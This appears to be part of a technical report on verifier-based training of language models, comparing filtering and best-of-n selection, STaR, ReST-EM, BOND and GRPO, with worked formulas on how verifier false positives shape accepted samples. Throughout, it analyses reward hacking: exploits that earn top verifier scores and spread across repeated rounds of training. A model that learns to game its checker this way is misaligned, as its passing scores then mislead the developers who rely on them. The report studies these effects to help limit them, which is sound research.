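A verifier that gives scores becomes a pass/fail filter once the developer sets a threshold. A higher threshold accepts fewer wrong responses but also rejects more correct ones. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots this trade-off with one point for each threshold, putting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the origin, where the verifier rejects everything, to the top right corner, where it accepts everything.

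Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that on a given prompt, this curve and the policy's success rate $p$ fully determine the accuracy of both rules. For filtering, the accuracy is the correct share of the accepted set, as in the audit formula, and each accepted response costs $1/a$ samples on average. For best-of-n with $n \geq 2$, the accuracy is

$$1 - (1-p)\,n\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{n-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F)),$$

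where $T(F)$ is the true positive rate at false positive rate $F$. Each value of $F$ corresponds to a wrong response at some position in the ranking, and $\psi(F)$ is the chance that another random response scores below it. The term subtracted from 1 is therefore the chance that a wrong response beats all the others.

Dorner and colleagues compared the rules at the same average number of samples. They found that filtering is at least as accurate as best-of-n if the ROC curve is concave, which means that a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of correctness as a lower one. Suppose, for example, that the verifier is perfect and the policy is right half the time. Best-of-2 fails whenever both samples are wrong, so it is right 75% of the time. Sampling until the verifier accepts also takes two samples on average, but it is right every time, because it stops after one sample if that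 sample is correct and uses the saved samples when the first two are wrong.

The advantage disappears as compute grows. When wrong responses can get scores as high as the best correct ones, both rules approach the accuracy

$$\frac{\lambda p}{\lambda p + (1-p)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. It measures how many times likelier a correct response is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top. With a success rate of 20%, the limit is 83% if $\lambda = 19$ and stays at 20% if $\lambda = 1$. It is zero if $\lambda = 0$, as with the exploit in the table, where nothing but exploits reaches the top. If some correct responses outscore every wrong one, both rules reach 100%.

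Gains at small $n$ depend on the opposite corner of the curve, where the verifier only has to recognize clearly bad responses. How well it does this barely constrains $\lambda$, so accuracy at small $n$ does not predict accuracy at large $n$. Dorner and colleagues proved that for nearly any best-of-n results up to a given $n$, there are two verifiers that closely match them, but as $n$ grows further, accuracy falls to zero with one and reaches 100% with the other. They also showed that, assuming each response is either right or wrong, more samples can make best-of-n worse only if the ROC curve is not concave.

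Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models as both policies and verifiers. Each verifier scored an answer from 0 to 10, usually five times, and they averaged the scores. On individual mathematics questions with 1,000 sampled answers each, the accuracy of both filtering and best-of-n closely matched predictions from the measured ROC curves. They then ran Qwen3-1.7B on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, limited filtering to 25 samples, and counted a question as wrong if the verifier accepted nothing. Filtering was more accurate than best-of-n at low compute, and the gap closed at higher compute. On GSM8K, 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, but their accuracies diverged as the number of samples grew.

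These experiments returned one answer per question and did not train a model. For training, filtering has the further advantage of producing more examples from the same number of samples. A filter may yield eight usable examples from sixteen samples, while best-of-16 yields one.

*ROC-n-reroll* also connects filtering to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the objective subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each accepted response by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to rejected ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this policy approaches the filtered distribution, in which rejected responses have zero probability and accepted ones keep their original proportions. An ideal policy-gradient run with a very weak penalty would therefore produce the same share of exploits as the accepted set. With no penalty,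 the objective no longer preserves those proportions, because any mixture of accepted responses earns the full reward, even one made up only of exploits.

### The ceiling that false positives impose

The limit on accuracy matters most when the policy is weak. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit for models of different strengths on MBPP and on HumanEval, a similar set of short programming tasks. It used the original tests as the verifier and much longer test suites to check whether accepted programs were correct, with at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

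Among programs that passed the tests, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong. For several of these models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of resampling could have matched that accuracy. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

The share of accepted samples that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent. Easy tasks pass within a few tries, so the tasks still without an accepted sample are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. In this model, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. That falls to 58% if the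 first acceptance comes on the second attempt and 42% if it comes on the third, then settles near 37%, the rate for hard tasks alone. *Mining or Synthesis?* found the same trend in mathematics through human re-grading.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that this harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free compute. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and they could not explain why. They suggest that the same ceiling limits training on filtered samples, but they did not train a model to test this. A training set with some wrong programs can still improve a policy, so the best number of attempts for training may differ from the best number for deployment.

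The ceiling holds for a fixed verifier. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, verifying its own samples, kept improving as both the number of samples and the effort spent checking them increased. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer score scales, repeated evaluation and separate criteria improve best-of-n selection. Repeated evaluation averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

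### Errors among the highest scores

Best-of-n depends mostly on how the verifier ranks the responses it scores highly. At $n = 64$, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so the verifier's average accuracy over all responses is weak evidence of how well it ranks the top ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed the same issue for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They assumed a verifier that ranks responses correctly except within one region, where it reverses their order. Reversing the order of the worst responses did little harm, while reversing that of the best looked harmless at a small KL divergence but lowered true quality as the divergence grew. A verifier that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly came close to the ideal result at moderate divergence.

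The damage in this model is limited, however. If the verifier reverses the ranking of the top 10% of responses, even unlimited optimization leads to responses at the 90th percentile of true quality. An exploit does more harm because it ranks a worthless response above good ones.

*Chasing the Tail* trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) that a language model checked one by one. The initial rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones, with ties counted as errors. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of excellent responses raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 49.2%. On health questions, the best refined rubrics raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4% and delayed the decline from over-optimization. The results support the emphasis on high scores,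 but the refinement also improved accuracy on weaker responses, and none of the runs used best-of-n.

Gui and colleagues showed that how well best-of-n works depends on the distribution of the verifier's errors. They modelled the score as true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps improving as $n$ grows. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the highest score eventually becomes unrelated to quality, and best-of-n falls back to the quality of a random sample. It can do even worse if the verifier's errors vary most on bad responses, because those responses then get most of the extreme scores.

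In *UniScale* (2026), the verifier separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81 over 105,840 scored samples. It gave wrong answers scattered scores instead of consistently high ones, so it had no fixed preference for them. But if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct answers, best-of-$n$ can still favour wrong answers when $n$ is large enough.

Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in public data, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt from each of four policies. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, responses in the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions involved programming. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and fell 5.9 percentage points by $n = 32$. With three others, accuracy at $n = 32$ was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than with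 a random choice.

They then used half of the data to choose a limit on $n$ and the other half to test it. The limit gained 9.2 points over best-of-32 on the six bad combinations, and 0.85 points on average over all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations about as well as their measure of the top scores did, so developers can use this standard figure as a warning. These reward models were all learned from data, so the results may not carry over to test suites or answer matchers.

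### Practical choices

For a verifier that gives only verdicts, filtering is the natural rule. With graded scores, a moderate threshold is usually safer than taking the maximum, because it doesn't depend on how the verifier ranks the top responses and doesn't become stricter as more responses are sampled. However, it can leave hard prompts with no examples. Best-of-n always selects an example, even when all $n$ responses are wrong, but this helps when quality varies by degree, as in writing. A compromise is to apply a threshold and then choose at random among the responses that pass. Choosing the highest-scoring of these instead is best-of-n again, with $n$ equal to the number of responses that passed.

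A developer who uses best-of-n can grade the top-scoring responses to a few hundred prompts with a more accurate method than the verifier, and stop increasing $n$ when the accuracy of those responses stops rising. This check doesn't show what happens at values of $n$ larger than those tested.

The policy has the most to learn from hard prompts, but resampling them until a response passes can select wrong responses if the verifier makes false positives. With the verifier from the audit example, a prompt that the policy solves once in a hundred tries yields an accepted response after about 17 samples, but that response is usually wrong. If the verifier makes only false negatives, resampling uses more compute but does no other harm. Drawing a fixed number of samples for every prompt avoids sampling until a false positive appears. The developer can also drop prompts whose acceptance rate is no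 higher than the measured false positive rate, though this will remove some solvable prompts.

A cap on accepted responses per prompt stops easy prompts from filling the training set and limits the damage from a single broken checker. Suppose a developer draws 64 samples for each of 100 prompts, and the verifier accepts 16 on each of 99 prompts but all 64 on the last because that prompt's test suite is faulty. Without a cap, the faulty prompt supplies 3.9% of the data, and with a cap of four it supplies 1%. However, as in the audit example, a cap gives more weight to hard prompts, where accepted responses are wrong more often. A cap works better if the developer first removes prompts with suspiciously few acceptances.

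Removing duplicates keeps the policy from training on the same text many times and preserves unusual solutions. But as on the pen prompt, it also changes the proportions of the accepted responses, which cancels the filter's main protection. The exploit from the table would enter the set with probability $1 - 0.999^n$, as in best-of-n. Once there, it would make up a fifth of the set if the correct solutions take four distinct forms. How much this matters depends on the errors, because deduplication reduces a fixed trick, such as a lone colon, to a single copy but does little against varied mistakes like those Zhang found. Removing only exact copies changes the proportions less than merging all solutions that use the same equations.

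A developer can use majority agreement as a second filter, keeping an accepted response only if its final answer is also the most common one among all samples for the prompt. This adds little when the verifier has an answer key, since accepted answers already match the key, but it is more useful with a judge model that has no key. If a policy is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer is almost always correct, and the filter removes nearly all of the judge's false positives. On a prompt where the policy is right 5% of the time and makes one particular mistake 20% of the time, the same filter discards every correct response and keeps the mistake whenever the judge accepts it. Stroebl and colleagues list this weakness on hard tasks among the known limits of majority voting, along with its poor fit to tasks without short, comparable answers. A developer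 can apply the filter only to prompts with a clear majority and set the others aside for a stronger verifier.

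## Fine-tuning on accepted samples and repeating the round

Repeating the round of sampling, selection and fine-tuning can remove a verifier's errors, preserve them or multiply them. The outcome depends on whether the errors are random or systematic, and on the selection rule.

### STaR and rationalization

Zelikman and colleagues ran their self-taught reasoner, STaR, on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

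1. GPT-J receives a few worked examples and a training question, then writes its reasoning and an answer. It writes one response per question, with little or no randomness.
2. A script compares each answer with the answer key and keeps the responses that match.
3. For each question that GPT-J got wrong, the script adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and GPT-J writes reasoning that leads to it. This step is called *rationalization*. The script again keeps only responses that end in the right answer.
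4. The script deletes the hints, so these training examples look as if the model had solved the question unaided.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original GPT-J on both groups of responses. The resulting model writes the responses in the next round.

Without rationalization, a question the model always fails contributes nothing to training, and progress stops once the model solves no new questions. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

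| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger than GPT-J, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. On addition problems with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. Without rationalization, GPT-J learned addition in stages, and did badly on sums of one length until it could do slightly shorter ones. Repeating the round helps mainly because a model that has learned to solve easier problems can produce its first correct solutions to harder ones.

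Rationalization also weakens the filter. In step 2, a right answer is some evidence of sound reasoning, but in step 3 the model can copy the answer from the hint. If it does so regardless of how good its reasoning is, the filter accepts sound and unsound reasoning at the same rate, and acceptance is no longer evidence of sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues saw such copying when they included hinted prompts in the training data. Asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

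Responses generated without a hint can also reach the right answer through irrelevant reasoning. One question asked where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran home, and the model generated the reasoning that squirrels are not small dogs, followed by the correct answer, "tree". When Zelikman and colleagues replaced rationalization with sampling at a higher temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more common), more right answers came with wrong reasoning and the trained models performed worse. On addition problems, the written steps became meaningless.

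The loop still seems to have improved the reasoning on average. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to prefer the explanation from the trained model. The test was small, and it measured how convincing the explanations were, which may differ from how sound they were.

### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a simpler loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and 64 for each of 2,342 programming tasks in the APPS dataset. They checked each solution against an answer key or test suite and kept at most ten that passed per problem. As in STaR, they fine-tuned the original model in each round and drew the next round's samples from the fine-tuned model.

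ReST-EM omits rationalization, because in preliminary experiments it substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. Instead, it samples at a temperature of 0.7, which had harmed GPT-J. The harm may have arisen because GPT-J solved few problems, so lucky guesses made up more of its accepted set. ReST-EM can still accept lucky guesses, because it checks only final answers and test results.

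The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting data and fitting a model to it. Singh and colleagues use it to show that each round improves a lower bound on the policy's chance of success. With pass/fail verdicts, the argument is short. Let $a$ be the policy's acceptance rate on a prompt and $q$ its distribution over accepted responses. For any policy $\pi'$ with acceptance rate $a'$,

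$$\log a' \ge -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi').$$

The old policy meets this bound with equality, because its divergence from $q$ is $-\log a$. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, fine-tuning on accepted samples lowers the divergence, so it cannot lower the acceptance rate. This guarantee covers only acceptance, and it holds even if the accepted responses are exploits.

The largest model gained 6.3 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. Training it on its own solutions also worked better than training it on human-written ones, even when each set had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. On MATH, accuracy rose to 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test accuracy even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a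 third as many training problems as MATH.

Accuracy on these test sets is weak evidence about false positives, because the same kinds of checker graded both the training samples and the test answers. Better evidence comes from a Hungarian high-school mathematics exam that Singh and colleagues graded by hand with the examiners' marking scheme. The model trained on MATH outscored every model in their comparison except GPT-4, so it had learned more than how to satisfy the checker.

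### Repeated filtering when the verdicts are fixed

To isolate the effect of repetition, assume perfect imitation: after each round, the policy writes accepted responses in exactly the proportions in which the filter let them through. Let $s(y)$ be the probability that the verifier accepts response $y$. Each round multiplies the probability of $y$ by $s(y)$ and rescales the total to 1, so after $k$ rounds

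$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, s(y)^k.$$

A deterministic verifier gives the same response the same verdict every time, so $s(y)$ is either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so $\pi_k$ is the same for every $k \geq 1$.

Suppose that 5% of the policy's responses to some prompt are correct and 10% are exploits, and that the verifier accepts both and rejects the other 85%. After one round, $5/15$ of the responses, or 33%, are correct and 67% are exploits. The verifier now accepts every response, so repeating the round doesn't change these shares. Exploits are still twice as common as correct responses, as they were before training.

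Accuracy as measured by the verifier rises from 15% to 100%. True accuracy also rises, from 5% to 33%, but the share of the policy's samples that are exploits grows from 10% to about 67%. A single round of RFT has the same effect, so repetition doesn't cause this growth.

In practice, one round of fine-tuning moves the policy only part of the way to the filtered distribution. If each round covers half the remaining distance, the exploit share rises from 10% to 38%, 53% and 60% over three rounds. The share of correct responses rises from 5% to 19%, 26% and 30%, so the ratio of exploits to correct responses stays at two to one. A developer who tracked only exploits might wrongly conclude that repetition favoured them.

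### Repeated filtering when the errors are random

Suppose the verifier has the error rates from the audit example (a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%), but makes its errors at random, independently each time it checks a response. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct response by 19. If the policy initially solves a prompt 5% of the time, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1:1 after one round, 19:1 after two and 361:1 after three, which means the policy is correct 50%, 95% and 99.7% of the time.

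A deterministic verifier with the same error rates would also bring the policy to 50% in the first round, but the policy would then stay there. The error rates from an audit therefore aren't enough to predict the effect of further rounds. Running the verifier several times on the same responses helps distinguish the two cases, because verdicts that change must be at least partly random. If they do change, the developer can get the benefit of repetition without retraining, by requiring several acceptances per sample. Requiring three gives the same odds of 361:1 and keeps 86% of the correct responses.

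Many judge models fall between these two cases, because their verdicts vary but some kinds of response pass more reliably than others. The factor $s(y)^k$ gives the most weight to responses the judge accepts most consistently. Suppose a policy writes one exploit for every 50 correct responses, and the judge always accepts the exploit but accepts correct responses only 80% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.25. Exploits grow from about 2% of responses to 4% after three rounds, 16% after ten and 63% after twenty. With such a judge, pass/fail filtering optimizes for acceptance in the long run, but a short experiment would barely show this.

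### Repeated best-of-n

Under repeated best-of-n, the policy stops changing only when all its responses get the top score. Let $F(y)$ again be the chance that a random response scores no higher than $y$. For the winner of $n$ samples, that chance is $F(y)^n$. If the policy learns to imitate the winners perfectly, a second round changes the chance to $(F(y)^n)^n = F(y)^{n^2}$. After $k$ rounds it is $F(y)^{n^k}$, so $k$ rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^k$.

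Three rounds at $n = 16$ are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096, but use only 48 samples per prompt. If one response in a thousand initially uses an exploit that gets the top score, about 98% ($1 - 0.999^{4096}$) use it after the three rounds. The table compares this with the two filtering examples.

| Selection rule | Undesired responses | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
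| Filter, fixed verdicts | Exploits | 10% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Filter, random errors | Wrong answers | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Best-of-16, exploit has top score | Exploits | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | 98.3% |

After $k$ rounds, the single-round limits on best-of-n still apply, but with $n^k$ in place of $n$. A pilot study at $n = 16$ tests only how well the verifier ranks responses in groups of 16. By the third round, training relies on how well it ranks the top few responses in several thousand.

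Some training methods use this compounding on purpose. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to reproduce best-of-n's output from a single sample. In the iterative version, the policy learns to match best-of-n applied to an *anchor*, a copy of the policy that the trainer updates during training. With $n = 2$, twelve perfect rounds would equal best-of-4,096. Google used a variant to train its open-weight Gemma 1.1 models.

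BOND's loss function combines supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n winners with a policy-gradient term that rewards the policy's own samples for ranking highly against the anchor's. In a summarization experiment, the reward from BOND with a fixed $n$ of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, while the iterative version with $n = 2$ or 4 kept improving. The reward was measured with the same model that guided training, so the continued rise could include exploitation of that model's errors. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an $n$ eventually over-optimizes the reward. Iteration removes the need to choose a large $n$ in advance, but running too many rounds has the same effect.

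A developer can also limit how far repeated best-of-n pushes a model towards top-scoring responses. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, analysed where the procedure converges if imitation is exact. Without correction, it converges to a policy that no other policy can outscore more than half the time, so it writes only top-scoring responses. If the developer instead blends each new policy with the starting one in suitable proportions, the procedure converges to a policy that balances the ranking of scores against the KL divergence from the starting model. An exploit with the top score still becomes more likely, but a strong enough pull towards the starting model limits the increase.

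### Where real training departs from perfect imitation

The derivations above treat each prompt separately, but all prompts share one set of parameters. Suppose the policy often writes an exploit on prompt A, while on prompt B it writes correct responses half the time and the same exploit once in a thousand tries. Filtering B alone would leave the exploit at 0.2% of accepted samples. If training on A makes the exploit more common everywhere and raises its rate on B to 5%, B's accepted set in the next round will contain about one exploit for every ten correct responses. This ratio can change again each round, even though B's verifier is deterministic and the filter preserves proportions among the responses it accepts. Exploits spread this way in later experiments in this report.

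Correct methods also spread between prompts, as in the addition experiment. The net effect of another round therefore depends on whether correct methods or tricks that exploit the verifier's mistakes transfer more easily. A trick that works on every prompt may have an advantage over a solution specific to one.

Real accepted sets are also finite, so the outcome depends partly on chance. If the developer keeps ten responses per prompt and the policy copies their proportions exactly, the share of exploits drifts from round to round until it reaches 0% or 100%. The share stays the same on average, so the chance of ending with only exploits equals their share of the first filtered distribution. In the example with fixed verdicts, about a third of such prompts would end with only correct responses and two thirds with only exploits. Taking few samples per prompt also gives little protection from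 rare exploits. An exploit that appears once in a thousand responses will probably be missing from 32 samples on one prompt, but a run like the MATH experiment, with 32 samples on each of 7,500 problems, would contain about 240 copies.

The same drift eliminates rare but correct solutions, so diversity should fall as rounds accumulate. Differences in prompt difficulty add to this loss. *STaR-SQL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a STaR loop to database queries and describes *tail narrowing*, in which solutions to easy questions come to dominate the training data. It counters this by sampling more responses to questions the model often fails, with the correct query as a hint. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 55.0% to 75.0% on a standard test, but the hints reintroduce the weakness of rationalization on the questions where sound reasoning is rarest.

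A few rounds of fine-tuning don't always reduce diversity. Singh and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, which falls if a model repeats a single approach. Their trained model beat the original at every $k$ they tested, although the gap was usually largest at $k = 1$. Accuracy on MATH with majority voting over 64 samples also improved, from 44.0% to 48.8%.

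### Errors that the verifier cannot see

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied what remains after repeated training with a fixed, imperfect verifier. A small student model answers each question, and the verifier accepts or rejects the answer. In their *corrective* loop, a stronger teacher model replaces the rejected answers, and the student trains on the replacements. In their *self-training* loop, the student also trains on its own accepted answers, as in expert iteration.

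Their argument splits the student's errors into those that the verifier detects, with mass $d_t$ in round $t$, and those that it accepts, with mass $b_t$. At the start, $b_0$ is the student's error rate multiplied by the verifier's false positive rate. Each round removes a fraction $c$ of the detectable errors. The accepted errors change only indirectly:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - \gamma\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) + \alpha\, b_t.$$

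Here $\gamma$ measures how far learning from detected errors also fixes undetected ones, and $\alpha$ measures how far training on accepted errors reinforces them. The corrective loop has $\alpha = 0$, so detectable errors vanish and accepted errors level off at $b_0 - \gamma d_0$. Self-training always leaves more accepted errors than this. The corrective loop is a milder case than ordinary expert iteration because a teacher supplies answers where the student fails. Without a teacher, pass/fail filtering shifts probability from rejected responses to accepted ones, both right and wrong, which is how exploits could grow from 10% to 67%.

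Rajput and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial classification task, using a verifier that accepted every answer for inputs in one fixed region. The student began with a 44% error rate and the verifier missed 76% of those errors, so 33% of the delivered answers were wrong. After eight rounds, averaged over 20 seeds, that share fell to 25% with the corrective loop and 30% with self-training. With a perfect verifier, it fell to zero. The error rate estimated with the faulty verifier stayed near 5% throughout.

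Some of this follows from the design, since no correction could come from the region where the verifier accepted everything. The design did not determine the size of the indirect improvement, which was large. The fitted $\gamma$ was about 0.83, so fixing ten detectable errors also removed about eight undetected ones. Rajput and colleagues had suggested that self-training could push accepted errors above their starting level, but it did not do so here.

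Their experiments with real language models did not test this prediction, because no version of the loop improved the student. The experiments used only the corrective loop, with one training seed. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the true error rate of the delivered answers on GSM8K ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This gap is good evidence that a verifier cannot measure its own false positives, but it does not show that imitating accepted samples preserves them in a real model.

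As the policy improves, the verifier's false positive rate may rise well above the rate measured in an audit. In an experiment that involved no training, Rajput and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and varied the student's size. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter student. The larger students made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were harder to detect. These were separate models rather than successive versions of one, so it is unknown how large the effect is within a training run.

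### Restarting from the base model or continuing from the last checkpoint

In each new round, the developer can fine-tune either the base model or the checkpoint from the previous round. STaR and ReST-EM both restart from the base model, mainly to limit overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two options using a PaLM 2 model trained on APPS. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, whose tasks it had not trained on. Continuing from the previous checkpoint seems to have made the model more specialized without improving its performance on the training task.

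Restarting each round from the base model resets the parameters, but the accepted set still comes from the latest model, so an exploit that became common in one round enters the next training set at its new rate. If fine-tuning made the policy reproduce the accepted set perfectly, the starting parameters would make no difference, and three rounds of best-of-16 would still amount to best-of-4,096. Restarting can only undo changes that training on the accepted set would not reproduce, such as a decline on other tasks.

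The most detailed comparison of starting points comes from reinforcement learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter model. In each round they collected preferences between pairs of responses from the latest policy and trained a new reward model to predict those preferences. A much larger reward model supplied the preferences and also served as the true reward.

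Restarting from the original fine-tuned model gave the best trade-off between true reward and KL divergence. Policies that continued from the last checkpoint over-optimized the reward model early and did not recover, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's outputs becoming less random, which left little for further training to select from. They also tried starting from a weighted average of the parameters before and after the previous round. This method improved steadily but never matched restarting, and the runs that had over-optimized most still did not recover.

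Restarting discarded whatever useful progress the previous policy had made, and for most methods the gains shrank after about three rounds. Wolf and colleagues also found that the reward model worked best when they trained it on preferences from all rounds so far, rather than only the newest.

These results support restarting, but they may overstate its value for expert iteration with a fixed verifier. In the PPO experiments, the restarted policy was trained against a new reward model, which had itself been trained on the previous policy's exploits. An answer matcher or test suite stays the same unless somebody repairs it, so a restarted policy is trained against the same flaws, on data that already contain the exploits. Restarting doesn't guarantee stability either. Rajput and colleagues retrained from the base model in every round, and their students still got worse.

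To discard exploits that have grown over earlier rounds, a developer has to draw the samples from the base model as well, which reduces the loop to a single round of RFT. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. One round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, compared with 41.9% for three ordinary rounds. Variation between training runs could explain part of this 1.6-point difference. On that task, sampling only from the base model kept most of the benefit of repetition and would have prevented any exploit from compounding.

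## How policy-gradient training treats the same errors

Perfect imitation of the accepted samples preserves the starting policy's ratio of exploits to correct answers. Policy-gradient training can begin with the same update but end with a very different ratio, because it keeps sampling from the policy it is changing.

### The gradient that both methods share

Take one prompt with acceptance rate $a$, and let $g_A$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the accepted responses. Imitation moves the parameters in the direction $g_A$. The REINFORCE gradient leaves out rejected responses when their reward is zero, as Zelikman and colleagues observed, and the remaining share $a$ of the samples contributes $g_A$ on average, so it equals

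$$\nabla_\theta\, a = a \cdot g_A.$$

On fresh samples from one prompt, the two methods therefore push the policy in the same direction.

REINFORCE and imitation can weight prompts differently. REINFORCE weights each prompt by its acceptance rate $a$. Imitation does the same if the developer draws the same number of samples for each prompt and trains on every accepted one. If the developer keeps one accepted response per prompt, every prompt counts equally, and the update raises the average of $\log a$ instead of the average of $a$.

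Subtracting a baseline, such as the group's average score, gives rejected responses a negative weight, but on fresh samples this leaves the expected direction unchanged. Probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over all responses is zero, and

$$a\, g_A + (1-a)\, g_R = 0,$$

where $g_R$ is the average over rejected responses. Pushing rejected responses down is, on average, the same as pushing accepted ones up. In a finite batch, the negative weights do matter, because they lower the probability of particular texts that the policy has just written, including correct ones such as "eight dollars" on the pen prompt.

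How often the trainer draws new samples matters more for exploits. RFT takes many steps on one fixed set of accepted samples, while policy-gradient training takes one or a few steps and then samples again.

### How GRPO weights a rare acceptance

If a share $a$ of the group passes, the rewards have mean $a$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, so GRPO's weights are

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}} \text{ if accepted}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}} \text{ if rejected}.$$

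At an acceptance rate of 5%, these are +4.36 and −0.23. If only one response in a group of twenty passes, it gets a push more than four times as strong as an accepted response would get on a prompt where half the group passes, whether it is correct or an exploit. The table applies the formula to the verifier from the audit example, which has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%.

| Success rate on the prompt | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted responses that are wrong | GRPO weight on each accepted response |
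|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 3.09 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% | 3.99 |

The acceptances most likely to be false thus get the largest weights. But a hard prompt has few accepted responses, so its total influence is smaller than these weights suggest. Summed over accepted and rejected responses, GRPO's expected update on a prompt is $\sqrt{a/(1-a)}\; g_A$. The multiplier is 0.23 at a 5% acceptance rate and 1 at 50%. The corresponding multipliers are 0.05 and 0.5 for REINFORCE, and both are 1 for imitation with one accepted response per prompt. Capping the accepted set at one response per prompt therefore gives hard prompts more influence relative to easier ones than GRPO does.

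### Why the more common response pulls ahead

Suppose that the policy can write only three responses to a prompt: an exploit with probability $h$, a correct answer with probability $c$, and a wrong answer that the verifier rejects. Each has its own parameter $\theta$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta}$ (a *softmax* policy). The acceptance rate is $a = h + c$, and its gradient is

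$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_h} = h(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_c} = c(1-a).$$

The log-odds of the exploit against the correct answer are $\log(h/c) = \theta_h - \theta_c$. If training follows the gradient, they change at a rate proportional to

$$(h - c)(1 - a).$$

Both responses earn the same reward per sample, but the policy produces one more often, so training reinforces that one more. Its lead grows until the verifier accepts nearly every sample and the factor $1-a$ approaches zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same example to show how an exploit can become more common at the expense of an equally rewarded correct answer.

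The previous section's example had 5% correct responses, 10% exploits and 85% rejected responses. Following the gradient from there in small steps gives these results:

| | Acceptance rate | Exploits | Correct | Exploits per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| During policy-gradient training | 46% | 34% | 11% | 3 |
| | 85% | 73% | 12% | 6 |
| | 96% | 88% | 8% | 11 |
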